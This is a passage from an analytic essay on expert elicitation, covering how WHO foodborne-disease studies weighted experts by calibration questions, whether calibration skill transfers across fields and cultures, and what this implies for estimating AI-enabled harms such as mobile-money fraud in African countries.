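Many panels in the 2026 study were small, even though the team borrowed experts to enlarge them. The team required at least four experts for each combination of hazard and country group, a minimum that comes from Cooke and Goossens. Before borrowing, only 35 of the 120 combinations of 40 hazards and three African groups had at least four experts, and none had more than eight. For Americas A, 33 of the 40 hazards had at least four.

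When a panel fell short, the team tried three remedies in order:

1. It merged the panel with one or more others from the same WHO region. Africa AB could join Africa C, for example.
2. If the whole region had fewer than four experts, it added panels from countries elsewhere with similar incomes.
3. If that was still not enough, it used every expert in the world who had judged the hazard.

About 34 per cent of the estimates came from a panel's own experts, 56 per cent from merging panels within a region and 10 per cent from merging them by income. Only two estimates required merging experts from the whole world. The team usually merged a poorer group with the next richest one, but made an exception when the richer group would have greatly outnumbered the others. For example, if group A had 22 experts, B had three and C had two, the team combined B and C and left A alone.

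Merged groups get identical estimates, which Pires and colleagues warn may hide real differences between regions. In the most extreme case, no expert gave estimates for hepatitis E in any part of Africa, so the African figures came entirely from experts who had judged other places. Those experts would also have answered food and disease questions for the regions they had chosen, which loses much of the benefit of tailoring questions to regions.

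The order of the remedies assumes that a neighbouring country is a better substitute than a distant one with a similar income. That is reasonable for diseases that depend on climate and diet, but less obviously so for AI harm. If people in Kenya and Bangladesh use the same payment app, fraud on it in Kenya might resemble fraud in Bangladesh more than fraud in a country bordering Kenya. Anyone who borrows experts for an AI panel should at least publish which estimates depend on them.

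### When a pool passes the test but gets the subject wrong

The calibration questions revealed one clear failure, on *Sarcocystis*, a parasite for which few people offered estimates. The experts' average accuracy was about 0.000004. Weighting them equally raised it only to 0.002, and weighting them by performance raised it only to 0.00001. Nane and colleagues advise treating the *Sarcocystis* results as unreliable. They argue that the other results are more believable because panels can fail the test.

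Pools that passed the test could still give implausible estimates. For *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that people can catch from food or soil, the pools had an average accuracy of 0.54 under equal weights and 0.20 under performance weights, both far above the threshold. Yet the specialists who reviewed the results for WHO found that the estimates contradicted the parasite's life cycle, and replaced them with figures from the first study. They also replaced estimates for a tapeworm, *Echinococcus multilocularis*, with the results of a systematic review. An expert can judge their own uncertainty about meat consumption and piped water well and still misunderstand how a particular parasite spreads.

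The reviewers sometimes deferred to the panel. They had assumed that people catch bovine tuberculosis only from food, but accepted the panel's reasons for thinking otherwise. They rejected a similar argument from the panel about *Listeria*. The published estimates therefore reflect both the classical model's weights and the reviewers' decisions, and for some hazards the reviewers' decisions had more influence.

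Review also helps explain why the two accounts of the 2026 study give different totals. The technical report by Nane and colleagues covers all 40 hazards the team asked about and counts 160 experts. The journal article by Pires and colleagues covers the 29 hazards for which WHO needed these estimates to calculate the burden of disease, and counts 146. It omits five of the six chemicals, three parasites, hepatitis E and two bacterial causes of food poisoning. Neither document says what happened to the other 14 experts. Most likely, some had judged only the omitted hazards, and WHO excluded others whose answers reviewers had questioned.

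Some evidence suggests that panels used local knowledge. In the three-country study, the pooled estimate of the share of illness from chicken meat that was due to chicken eaten outside the home was about half for Burkina Faso and about a fifth for Ethiopia. Sapp and colleagues note that this matches a known difference in street food's share of chicken consumption in the two countries. For 25 hazards in the 2026 study, Pires and colleagues were able to compare the regional estimates with national ones from other research, and the rankings of infection sources were generally similar. These checks support the panels' estimates overall but can't show whether performance weights improved them.

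### The region judged is not the expert's origin

All the regional scores above refer to the places the experts judged, not the places they came from. The panel for Africa C, for example, could include an epidemiologist from Copenhagen who has worked in Ghana. A map in a companion article to the first study, *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, shows where its experts had worked. For most hazards other than gut infections, each expert in that study was asked to judge all 14 groups of countries. *Research Synthesis Methods in an Age of Globalized Risks* (2016), which discusses lessons from the same study, lists deciding what counts as expertise in a global setting among the main difficulties.

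Outsiders cannot use the 2026 data to compare experts by country. The technical report lists the experts' names without their countries and labels the scores with anonymous codes. According to its caption, a supplementary file for the first WHO study contains the experts' names and scores, but the article describes the scores as anonymous. If the file does include the names, someone could look up where each expert trained and worked. The three-country study comes closest to testing African experts specifically, because the team recruited separately for each country, but the team did not publish the experts' nationalities or a comparison group.

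WHO and the Delft team could probably compare experts from different parts of the world, since the experts sent in their CVs. Scores on the full set of 13 questions would be a poor basis, because panels for different regions answered different questions. But every panel on a diarrhoeal disease appears to have received the same six questions, on meat consumption, underweight children, and water and sanitation. The team could check how often the ranges given by experts from each part of the world contained the correct answers to those six. Six questions are too few to rank individuals, and one odd result could distort the comparison for a whole group.

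## Experiments with calibration questions from other fields

Many of the WHO panels answered calibration questions that were only distantly related to their targets, but neither study compared the resulting weights with weights from closer questions. An experiment published in 2021 made this comparison to find out whether, when good calibration questions are hard to find, an analyst should weight the experts equally or score them on less relevant questions that are easier to find. The researchers therefore included many "irrelevant" questions, which analysts would ordinarily consider outside the field, in their calibration sets and checked how the weighted pools performed out of sample.

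### Four results that seem to conflict

The experiment had four main results:

- Weights from irrelevant questions did about as well as weights from relevant ones.
- Performance weights beat equal weights on the combined score, but not on statistical accuracy.
- Experts could not adapt their knowledge to very different fields.
- Good in-sample results did not reliably predict how well the pools would do out-of-sample on irrelevant questions.

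The researchers advise analysts who can't find relevant questions to use equal weights and to improve the experts' judgements in other ways. That may seem an odd conclusion to draw from the first result. These invented out-of-sample scores show how the first two results can both hold:

| Pool | Statistical accuracy | Information | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
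| Performance weights from relevant questions | 0.45 | 1.0 | 0.45 |
| Performance weights from irrelevant questions | 0.44 | 1.0 | 0.44 |

In this example, it hardly matters which questions set the weights, because both sets make the pooled estimate narrower but not more accurate. Only the first of the four results supports borrowing questions from other fields, and only weakly. In that result, irrelevant questions were about as useful as relevant ones, but the relevant ones were no better than a simple average on accuracy.

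A pool can also become narrower without any skill carrying over between fields. Performance weighting usually concentrates the weight on a few people, and a pool of two or three experts tends to be narrower than a pool of ten, however they are chosen. On a short test, the narrower pool can then score higher even if it is badly overconfident. In the earlier example of a two-question test, an overconfident pool averaged 0.33 on accuracy and a perfectly calibrated one 0.56. If their information scores are 1.2 and 0.6, the overconfident pool has the higher average combined score, 0.40 compared with 0.34. A fairer test would compare performance weights with equally concentrated weights assigned to experts at random.

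The third result doesn't contradict the first, because weights depend on how experts compare with one another. If everyone does worse outside their own field, the ranking can stay the same while all the scores fall. It is also possible that the ranking changed but the weights from relevant questions were too unstable to do better.

The fourth result matters most for AI harm. If a panel answers calibration questions about public health and target questions about AI-enabled fraud, the targets are as far from the calibration questions as the irrelevant questions were in this experiment. The weighted pool might do very well on the health questions, even on some held back to test it, but this wouldn't show how well it does on fraud.

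The combined score rose in the same experiment, so someone who shares Cooke's view that narrower ranges can justify some loss of accuracy could read it as a case for borrowing questions. The researchers' advice makes sense if accuracy comes first. I would put accuracy first for AI harm too, because nobody is likely to discover soon that a range was too narrow.

Experts can revise their first answers before those answers are weighted equally. In a reliability assessment for the Australian Department of Defence, the average expert's 90 per cent ranges contained the true value only 36 per cent of the time. Pooling the answers with equal weights improved calibration, and so did letting the experts discuss and revise their estimates. Performance weights then added precision. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* describes the procedure, in which experts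 answer privately, see how their answers compare with the group's, discuss the differences and answer again. In a study of natural resource management, the second answers were better than the first. Of these steps, only performance weighting requires calibration questions.

### Teachers who lost their advantage

The 1988 experiment with teachers and students gives less support for using calibration questions borrowed from other fields. The teachers did better than the students on technical questions but not on general knowledge. If an analyst had put both groups on one panel about a technical subject and weighted them by their general-knowledge scores, the weights would not have reflected the teachers' technical advantage.

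This fits a wider pattern in research on expertise. According to the book chapter *Improving the Reliability of Judgements*, experts perform surprisingly poorly outside their own narrow area, however impressive they are within it.

The teacher–student result and the 2021 experiment are compatible if the relevance of calibration questions matters more when panelists differ widely in what they know. Teachers know far more than students about technical subjects, and only technical questions reveal this. Specialists with similar knowledge may differ mostly because of luck and their habits in stating uncertainty, and questions from many fields could detect those habits. A panel on AI harm is likely to resemble the mixed group of teachers and students, because it might include machine-learning engineers, lawyers, health officials and people who handle fraud complaints.

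However, the experiment compared groups, while weights depend on each expert's performance. It doesn't show whether the teacher who was best calibrated on technical questions was also best calibrated on general knowledge.

### Do people keep their habits in other fields?

Psychologists have studied individuals more directly. In *I Know I Know It, I Know I Saw It*, Bornstein and Zickafoose (1999) tested whether someone's overconfidence about general knowledge predicts their overconfidence as an eyewitness. They had a practical use in mind, much like borrowing calibration questions. A court cannot check most of what a witness remembers, but it could give the witness a general-knowledge test and treat their confidence with more caution if they did badly.

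In the first experiment, two people spoke to a psychology class at Louisiana State University and handed out a general-knowledge test. Two to seven days later, the students answered questions about the visitors, such as the colour of a speaker's shirt. Each test had 46 questions with four possible answers, and students rated their confidence in each answer from 25 per cent (a guess) to 100 per cent. The 117 students with complete results were right on 31 per cent of the general-knowledge questions, with an average confidence of 47 per cent. They were right on 55 per cent of the eyewitness questions, with an average confidence of 74 per cent.

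In the second experiment, a film clip replaced the visitors, and 96 students took two tests of about equal difficulty. The table shows how strongly their results on the two tests were correlated.

| Measure | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were right | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Average confidence | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Overconfidence (average confidence minus share right) | 0.34 | 0.17 |
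| Calibration (match between confidence and share right at each confidence level) | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Resolution (higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones) | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Students who knew more in one domain did not know much more in the other, but confident students tended to be confident in both. This tendency probably explains much of the stability in overconfidence. Bornstein and Zickafoose point out that it can't explain the correlations for resolution, although these are small.

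These correlations are too low to support strong weights. Bornstein and Zickafoose calculate that overconfidence on one test explains at most 12 per cent of the variation in overconfidence on the other. Suppose you pick two students at random and note which was less overconfident about general knowledge. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.34 means that the same student would also be less overconfident as an eyewitness about 61 per cent of the time. With a correlation of 0.17, this falls to 55 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

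A weak correlation between scores on calibration questions and performance on target questions matters more when a method can give one expert all the weight. If ten experts answer calibration questions from another field, and the correlation is 0.34, the top scorer will on average be only about half a standard deviation better than the panel's average on the target questions. This justifies giving that expert somewhat more weight, but not ignoring the other nine.

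Ten calibration questions would also measure people less reliably than 46 do. Suppose, for illustration, that two 46-question tests in the same domain would correlate at 0.8. Cutting the borrowed test to ten questions would then lower the correlation of 0.34 to about 0.26. These figures may not apply to specialists who state percentiles, because the students were not experts and chose between four answers.

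### Four domains instead of two

Dentakos, Saoud and colleagues (2019), in *Does domain matter?*, tested 136 people on general knowledge, financial calculations, probability calculations and recognising emotions. People who resisted overconfidence in one domain tended to do so in the others, which the researchers interpret as a general confidence trait. Resolution did not carry over across domains. Cognitive ability predicted calibration more consistently than resolution, and the results for emotion recognition differed most from those for the other domains.

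The difference between calibration and resolution affects the choice between item weights and global weights. Item weights work only if experts give wider ranges on subjects they know less about. This ability is similar to resolution, because it requires people to tell what they know from what they don't. Dentakos and colleagues found no differences between people in this ability that were stable across domains, and Bornstein and Zickafoose found only weak ones. An expert who sensibly widens their ranges on unfamiliar health questions may therefore fail to do so on unfamiliar questions about AI. An analyst who borrows calibration questions from another field thus has less reason to trust item weights than global weights.

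The classical model penalises both overconfidence and medians that are consistently too high or too low. In an example from Hemming, an expert's 90 per cent ranges contain nine of ten true values, as they should, but all ten values lie below the medians and the expert scores only 0.003. The width of someone's ranges could well be a personal habit. Whether their medians are too high or too low probably depends more on the subject, since a person can overestimate deaths from disease and underestimate losses from fraud. Questions borrowed from another field combine both faults in a single score, although only overconfidence is likely to carry over.

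Analysts can't easily avoid the problem by asking experts to rate their own knowledge of each subject. Hemming reports correlations between self-ratings and performance of −0.01 to −0.17, none statistically significant.

### Superforecasters

The best case for a general skill comes from forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Thousands of people predicted political and economic events, and each year the organisers named the top 2 per cent "superforecasters". They came from fields as different as pharmacy, photography and law, and none specialised in the whole range of topics, yet they stayed accurate in later years. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites an analysis in which they were roughly 30 per cent more accurate than US intelligence analysts on the same questions.

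Mellers and colleagues then tested whether superforecasters also did better on other kinds of judgement. In two surveys, superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates interpreted phrases such as "almost certain", chose which evidence to collect, and solved probability problems. One problem asked for the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given the test's error rates. Forty per cent of superforecasters came within a percentage point of the correct answer, 7.8 per cent, compared with 18 per cent of ordinary forecasters and 11 per cent of undergraduates.

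Superforecasters came first or tied for first on every task. Correlations between the skills ranged from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaged 0.20. A composite of all the tasks correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other. Mellers and colleagues put these correlations at 0.73 and 0.84 after correcting for measurement error. They suggest that good judgement may be more of a single skill than psychologists had supposed.

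The corrected figures don't help an analyst set weights, because the analyst has only the experts' actual scores, errors included. The composite also compares very different groups. The forecasters were 37 years old on average and all had degrees, while the undergraduates were about 20 and had none. The superforecasters had worked in elite teams, whereas the ordinary forecasters had worked alone and without training in probability. Some of the differences may reflect education or practice. None of the tasks tested whether people could give accurate ranges for unknown quantities in another field.

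The tournaments show that people who judge uncertainty well can beat specialists across a wide range of subjects. But the organisers found these people by scoring thousands of participants on many questions over several years. Cooke told Nane and Hanea that this takes too much time and too many experts to be used for problems in science and engineering. The method is even less practical in a country with a dozen suitable experts on AI harm.

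### Training carries over only in part

If calibration is partly a habit, training in one field might improve it in every field. Analysts could then prepare experts to estimate AI harm by training them on subjects with plenty of known answers. Whether training helps is a separate question from whether weights carry over between fields. Training could improve every expert without changing their ranking, and experts could rank the same in two fields even if training helped in neither.

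Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, studied 54 current and recent petroleum engineering students in Adelaide. The students gave 80 per cent ranges for 30 general-knowledge questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses. The researchers then sent 27 of them a document that showed how overconfident they had been and advised them to give wider ranges. Both groups then answered 20 more general-knowledge questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer sandstone is than coal.

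| Test | Trained students: share of ranges containing the truth | Untrained students |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, before training | 42% | About half |
| General knowledge, after training | About 60% | About half |
| Petroleum engineering, after training | 50% | About half |

The training clearly helped with general knowledge, although the students' ranges still contained the right answer well under 80 per cent of the time. The results for petroleum engineering are ambiguous. The trained students did significantly better than on their first test, which suggests that about half of the improvement carried over, but they did no better than the untrained students, which suggests that none of it did. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was incomplete.

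The experiment was small, and its design had weaknesses. The researchers moved two students who failed a quiz on the training material to the untrained group, which left 25 trained students and 29 untrained ones. Of the untrained group, 72 per cent had already taken a course that covered calibration, compared with 40 per cent of the trained group. This imbalance may matter little, because students who had taken the course were no better calibrated than the others. That result also suggests that the benefits of such courses fade without practice.

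Earlier experiments had similar results. Babadimas and colleagues cite 1961 work by Adams and Adams, in which training on several tasks improved calibration on a new task, but less than on the practised ones. In a 1980 experiment by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, training helped with similar tasks but not with dissimilar ones. In Bornstein and Zickafoose's second experiment, telling students that they or people in general were overconfident cut their average overconfidence as eyewitnesses from 17 to 6 percentage points. The students became less confident, but their calibration scores did not improve, so they were no better at matching their confidence to their chances of being right.

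Babadimas and colleagues suspect that the students didn't recognise that the lesson applied to their own subject. If so, an easy remedy to try is telling people explicitly to use the training on the new questions. They propose this as a follow-up but did not test it.

Partial transfer creates a risk for studies that train experts before scoring them, as WHO did in its 2026 study. If the practice questions resemble the calibration questions more than the target questions, training may improve the experts' scores more than it improves the reliability of their target estimates. Experts who practised on health statistics and then scored well on calibration questions about them could still give ranges for AI harm that are far too narrow. Practice on even a few questions about AI would probably reduce this risk.

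### When the gap is within one industry

Weights can fail even when the calibration questions come from a field much closer to that of the target questions. In *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) asked eight specialists how steel and its raw materials move through the US economy. They weighted the specialists by their performance on nine calibration questions with answers from the US Geological Survey. The weights ranged from below 0.001 to 0.299.

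One of the 23 target questions concerned the share of pig iron that goes into basic oxygen furnaces, which turn it into steel. Seven experts said most of it does. The expert with the highest weight said less than half does, but industry data contradicted that answer. Performance weighting gave that expert nearly a third of the total weight, compared with an eighth under equal weighting, and the pooled distribution became almost flat.

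Dong and colleagues suggest that the expert may have known some parts of the industry better than others. Someone can be an authority on recycling steel and know little about making it from ore. Weighting experts separately for each area would help, but each area would need its own calibration questions. The wrong answer shows that an expert who does well on one part of a subject may do badly on another, even when all the questions concern the same metal in the same country. A single wrong answer doesn't show that the weights were worse overall, since the same expert may have improved other estimates.

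### What the borrowed field would need to share with AI harm

A ranking of experts holds in a new field only if the reasons some of them did better also apply there. One reason is how much each person knows about the subject. In an invented panel, an epidemiologist from Accra, a machine-learning engineer from Nairobi and a consumer lawyer from Lagos answer ten questions about public health. The epidemiologist's ranges miss one true value, and the other two experts' ranges miss four each. If all three have the same information score and pass the cut-off, the epidemiologist gets about 80 per cent of the weight and the others about 10 per cent each. But the epidemiologist may well know the least of the three about losses from voice-cloning fraud.

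An analyst could choose calibration questions on a subject equally unfamiliar to every expert, such as rainfall or school enrolment. No expert would then have the advantage of knowing the subject, but the test would measure little except general habits of estimation, which only weakly predict performance in another field. Mixing subjects is a better compromise because no single profession would benefit from all the questions, and the questions would be more independent of one another.

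The same way of estimating change should also work in both fields. Figures for child mortality or access to piped water usually move slowly, so an expert who starts from last year's number and allows for a small change will do well. But losses from a new kind of AI-enabled fraud could multiply within a year, and the same expert's ranges would then be much too narrow. A colleague who seemed needlessly uncertain about piped water might be right about the fraud. Borrowed questions about abrupt changes, such as the early spread of mobile money or a new disease, would be a closer match.

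People who estimate AI harm also rarely find out whether they were right. Mellers and colleagues name weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as groups who are well calibrated in their own work, where they get this feedback regularly. An expert who learned to judge uncertainty about disease by checking their estimates against years of surveillance reports may not be helped by that experience when estimating harms that nobody counts.

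Before using weights based on questions from other fields, analysts can partly check whether they are likely to hold for AI harm. They could ask the panel ten questions from each of two fields, such as health and telecommunications, and calculate a separate set of weights for each. If the two sets give high weights to different experts, there is little reason to expect either to hold for AI harm. Similar weights would be more encouraging, but they might only mean that health and telecommunications statistics resemble each other more than either resembles AI harm.

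A proper test needs some questions about AI with known answers, and many more people than one panel contains. With ten experts, a correlation between performance in two fields must exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, well above any that Bornstein and Zickafoose found. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 experts. They could reach that number by giving the same borrowed questions and the same AI questions to panels in several countries. They would then have to allow for differences between the panels in how people state their confidence, because a difference between countries could otherwise be mistaken for a skill that carries over between fields.

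## Comparisons of confidence across countries

If experts from one country habitually give narrower ranges than experts from another, the classical model tends to give them less weight. Psychologists have compared confidence between countries since the 1970s, and the early studies found more overconfidence in several parts of Asia than in Britain or the United States. Later results are mixed, and hardly any of the research involves Africans or experts, so it gives no good reason to expect an African panel to be worse calibrated than a European one.

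An expert may score low because they habitually give ranges that are too narrow, which is what the score is meant to detect. They may also score low because they know little about the particular questions and fail to allow for it, or because they have trouble with the language of the questions or the idea of a 5th percentile. Results from one list of questions can't distinguish between these causes.

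### The early comparisons

In the 1960s the psychologist Lawrence Phillips noticed that Asian students in the United States seemed to judge probabilities differently from other students. Phillips and George Wright later studied this in Britain, Hong Kong, Indonesia and Malaysia. They asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, like "Which is farther north, London or New York?" People chose an answer and stated their confidence in it, from 50 per cent (a guess) to 100 per cent.

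The Asian groups were more overconfident, and more often claimed to be certain when they were wrong. Wright, Phillips and colleagues (1978), in *Cultural differences in probabilistic thinking*, checked whether vocabulary explained the differences. The number of Indonesian words for probability did not account for them, and neither did how well Malay participants understood the English words. Wright and Phillips (1980), in *Cultural variation in probabilistic thinking*, found that being raised in an Asian or a British culture mattered more than occupation, religion or sex.

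Yates, Zhu and colleagues (1989), in *Probability Judgment Accuracy*, pointed out a weakness in this work. People are usually more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones, and some of the lists may have been harder for the Asian participants. The team therefore chose 29 questions that they expected to be equally hard in China and the United States, and gave them to 62 people in Beijing, mostly students, and 44 students in Michigan. They also tested 92 students in Japan on a longer list. These are the median results:

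| | China | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 69.0% | 65.5% | 65.5% |
| Overconfidence (average confidence minus share right) | 13.4 points | 7.2 points | 8.4 points |
| Extra confidence in right answers compared with wrong ones | 11.7 points | 8.9 points | 9.9 points |

The Chinese participants were more overconfident although they got slightly more answers right, so harder questions can't explain the gap. But they were also better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. These two differences roughly cancelled out, so the three groups had almost the same Brier score, which reflects both. Statistical accuracy in the classical model measures only calibration, so it could penalise a group whose judgements were just as good overall.

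The Japanese and Turkish results make it hard to attribute these differences to a general "Asian" way of thinking. *Probability judgment accuracy for general knowledge* reports that Turkish participants were worse calibrated than Americans but better at telling right answers from wrong ones, a pattern similar to that of Chinese participants. The paper interprets this as support for a socioeconomic explanation, such as Yates and colleagues' earlier suggestion that technologically oriented societies may demand more precision about uncertainty.

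### A test with percentiles

The third experiment in the same article by Yates and colleagues is the most relevant to the classical model because participants gave percentiles. Sixty students in Beijing and 54 in Michigan each judged 20 quantities. Some were the same for both groups, such as the area of Australia. Others were local counterparts, such as the temperature on a coming day in Guangzhou for the Chinese students and in Miami for the Americans. The true value should have fallen outside the range between a student's 1st and 99th percentiles only 2 per cent of the time.

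| True values outside the range | Chinese students | American students |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities that already had a value | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| Future quantities | 53.2% | 41.4% |

Both groups were very overconfident, and the difference between them was small by comparison. Both did better on future quantities, which is mildly encouraging for analysts who use predictions as calibration questions. However, the local versions of the questions may not have been equally hard, since temperatures are easier to predict in some cities and seasons than in others.

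### Newer studies disagree

Overconfidence can mean thinking you did better than you really did (overestimation), thinking you outrank more people than you do (overplacement), or being too sure that your beliefs are accurate (overprecision). Overprecision matters most for the classical model because it includes giving ranges that are too narrow.

*Overconfidence Across Cultures* (Moore, Dev and Goncharova, 2018) measured all three kinds of overconfidence in two studies, one comparing people in the United States and Britain with people in India and China, and the other comparing Americans with Indians. Indian participants overestimated their performance more, but overprecision did not differ consistently between cultures. A conference poster by the same team that May, *Cultural Differences in Overconfidence*, had reported greater overprecision in "collectivistic" cultures. Because the overprecision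 result changed between the poster and the paper, it is a poor basis for predicting how a panel will behave.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, tested 319 students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada. The students spread ten coins or tokens over ten bands to show where they expected to rank on a maths test and an empathy test. Those with coins could win the money they placed in the correct band. Before the empathy test, with no money at stake, Hong Kong students spread their tokens more widely than Canadians of European descent, by about half a standard deviation. With money at stake, the Hong Kong students' spread was wider still, while the Canadians' barely changed.

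Hong Kong was one of the places where Wright and Phillips had found more overconfidence than in Britain. The newer result shows that the order of countries can depend on the task and the stakes, so telling experts that their answers will determine their weight might affect some panels more than others. It doesn't refute Wright and Phillips, because the students were judging their own rank and the researchers could not say how wide a spread would have been correct.

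### Knowing less can look like overconfidence

In *Over/Under Confidence*, Burns and Luo (2014) avoided some of the difficulties of comparing countries by testing 774 students at one Sydney university and grouping them by first language. Each student answered 16 general-knowledge questions, half with two possible answers and half with four.

| First language | Two options: right | Two options: confidence | Four options: right | Four options: confidence |
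|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76.2% | 71.9% | 64.6% | 55.2% |
| East Asian language | 64.7% | 66.3% | 52.0% | 50.2% |
| Other | 73.4% | 70.7% | 58.4% | 52.5% |

Speakers of East Asian languages got about 12 percentage points fewer answers right than native English speakers, but were only 5 or 6 points less confident. They were the best calibrated of the three groups because the other two were underconfident. On harder questions, the same habits might have made them look the most overconfident.

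Stankov and Lee (2014), in *Overconfidence across world regions*, found a similar pattern on a cognitive test in 33 nations. Scores varied more between regions than confidence did, so regions with lower scores showed more overconfidence. But differences in scores don't fully explain differences in overconfidence. The Chinese students in the 1989 experiment knew as much as the Americans, and *Cultural Differences in Answerability Judgments* cites other research in which the difference between Asian and Western participants remained after accounting for the number of right answers.

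There is very little evidence from Africa. The comparisons above that name their countries cover only Europe, Asia, North America and Australia. Stankov and Lee's sample was broader, but their participants rated their confidence in test answers rather than giving ranges for unknown quantities. The three African food safety panels did give ranges and scored badly, but no comparison group answered the same questions.

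### Language and format

Answering in a second language can cause misreadings, and the language of the answers may also affect calibration. *Culture and Probability Judgment Accuracy* compared 108 Americans with 100 Mexicans, then randomly assigned 195 bilingual Mexican Americans to answer in English or Spanish. It found differences in both parts of the study. Language is unlikely to explain everything, since Wright and Phillips found their difference whether people answered in English or in their own language.

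The percentile format makes most people look overconfident. Yates and colleagues chose it but acknowledged that other methods produce less overconfidence. In one alternative, people divide 100 per cent among several intervals, and the analyst works out the range from their answers. Hu and Simmons (2019) cite earlier research in which this method produced wider ranges that more often contained the truth.

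If the percentile format affected all experts equally, it would lower all the scores without necessarily changing the ranking. It is unfair if some experts have used percentiles for years and others first met them in a training video. An economist at a central bank may think in percentiles every week, while a lawyer who handles fraud complaints may read "5th percentile" as "the lowest figure I would normally expect". That lawyer's ranges will be too narrow, even if their sense of what is likely is good. The Turkish study is somewhat reassuring, because it found the same difference between countries whether people answered with probabilities, pie diagrams or odds, but it did not test percentiles.

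### How European questions could lower an African expert's weight

Suppose a panel of two experts has to estimate losses from mobile-money fraud in Uganda. One investigates this fraud in Kampala, and the other studies card fraud in Lisbon. The analyst can't find enough Ugandan figures, so all ten calibration questions come from European payment statistics. Each answer is a number from 0 to 100.

The Lisbon expert knows these statistics well and gives percentile values such as 40, 50 and 60. Two of the ten true values fall outside this expert's ranges, one above and one below, which still earns the highest accuracy score possible with ten questions. The Kampala expert gives ranges of the same width, as if the questions were about Uganda, and misses four true values, two on each side. If the Kampala expert recognised this gap in knowledge and doubled the width of every range, only two misses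 would remain, one on each side, as the second row of the table shows with the Lisbon expert's answers unchanged.

| Kampala expert's ranges | Misses | Statistical accuracy | Information | Kampala expert's weight | Lisbon expert's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same width as the Lisbon expert's | 4 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 11% | 89% |
| Twice as wide | 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 32% | 68% |

In the first case, the Kampala expert, who knows most about Ugandan fraud, has about a ninth of the weight, and a higher cut-off would reduce that to zero. Wider ranges triple this expert's weight, but it is still less than half the Lisbon expert's, because global weights apply the Kampala expert's low information score to the Ugandan questions too.

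Item weights could correct this by giving the Kampala expert more weight on Ugandan questions. If the Kampala expert gives 40, 50 and 60 on one such question, and the Lisbon expert sensibly gives a wider range of 30, 50 and 70, their weights become 68 and 32 per cent. This works only if the Lisbon expert notices how little they know about Uganda. If they give an equally narrow range, the two experts get equal weight, and the European questions would not have revealed the mistake.

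A defender of the scores could reasonably reply that the Kampala expert was free to give wider ranges and was at fault for not doing so, especially since everyone who estimates AI harm has to judge unfamiliar things. But the Lisbon expert answered familiar questions and was never tested on recognising the limits of their knowledge. The comparison would be fairer if both experts answered some questions about Uganda and some about Europe.

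Questions need more than translation to suit the people who answer them. *Differential pathways from personality to risk-taking* describes a test of 90 per cent ranges that researchers adapted for Chinese participants, but the test includes a question about the year of Mozart's birth.

### How to tell the causes apart

An analyst could give the same experts two matched sets of questions, one about their own region and one about another. For example, Ugandan and Portuguese experts would both answer questions about Uganda and about Portugal. The analyst would also need to randomly vary the language or format, because habitually giving narrow ranges and misunderstanding percentiles would each cause misses on both sets. The table shows what each cause would produce on its own.

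| Cause of the low score | Questions about home | Questions about the other region | Effect of a clearer format or the expert's first language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of giving narrow ranges | Too many misses | Too many misses | Little |
| Unfamiliar questions, with no allowance for this | About the right number | Too many misses | Little |
| Trouble with language or format | Too many misses | Too many misses | Fewer misses |

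If the Portuguese experts did as badly on Ugandan questions as the Ugandans did on Portuguese ones, unfamiliarity would be the likely cause, and neither group would be more overconfident than the other. The analyst should also compare the widths of each group's ranges for the two regions. Experts who give wider ranges for the other region have noticed that they know less about it, even if those ranges are still too narrow.

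The hard part is making the question sets equally difficult. Analysts could pair figures that have varied by similar amounts in past years, such as mobile-money complaints in one country and card complaints in the other. They could also draw questions at random from comparable statistical tables, since people who write questions may favour surprising facts. *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* cites evidence that overconfidence often shrinks or disappears when researchers sample questions at random.

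Each set would need more than ten questions. If everyone misses one of ten questions because its answer is odd, the group's success rate falls by 10 percentage points, which is about the difference between the Chinese and American students in the percentile experiment.

### Why a national average should not change anyone's weight

Most of these studies tested students on general knowledge. Wright and Phillips also tested managers and clerical workers, but not as specialists judging their own field. Yates and colleagues called for tests of professionals such as doctors and economic forecasters.

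Even a well-established national difference would reveal little about any one expert. In the percentile experiment, the reported test result implies that the two groups' averages differed by about half a standard deviation. If the students' results were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen Chinese student would have been more overconfident than a randomly chosen American about 64 per cent of the time.

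The classical model weights experts individually by their own answers, so an expert whose ranges are too narrow already gets a lower weight. Lowering that weight again because of the expert's nationality would penalise the same fault twice, and would also penalise compatriots who don't share it. Raising the scores of a whole group would be just as arbitrary, because it would reward overconfident members along with those for whom the questions were unfair.

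An expert's score from ten questions is noisy, and group averages could in principle make it more reliable. The averages would have to come from similar experts answering similar questions, and no such averages exist for African specialists. If matched questions showed that some panelists had misunderstood the percentile format, the analyst could retrain them and retest them on new questions before setting any weights.

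## How AI harm has been estimated without calibration questions

The main studies of AI harm from 2025 and 2026 avoided the problem of unfair calibration questions by not weighting experts by performance. The researchers averaged the answers, usually after the experts had seen or discussed one another's reasons. These averages depend heavily on who takes part, and hardly any of the known participants were African.

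### Two Africans among 211 experts

The largest study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

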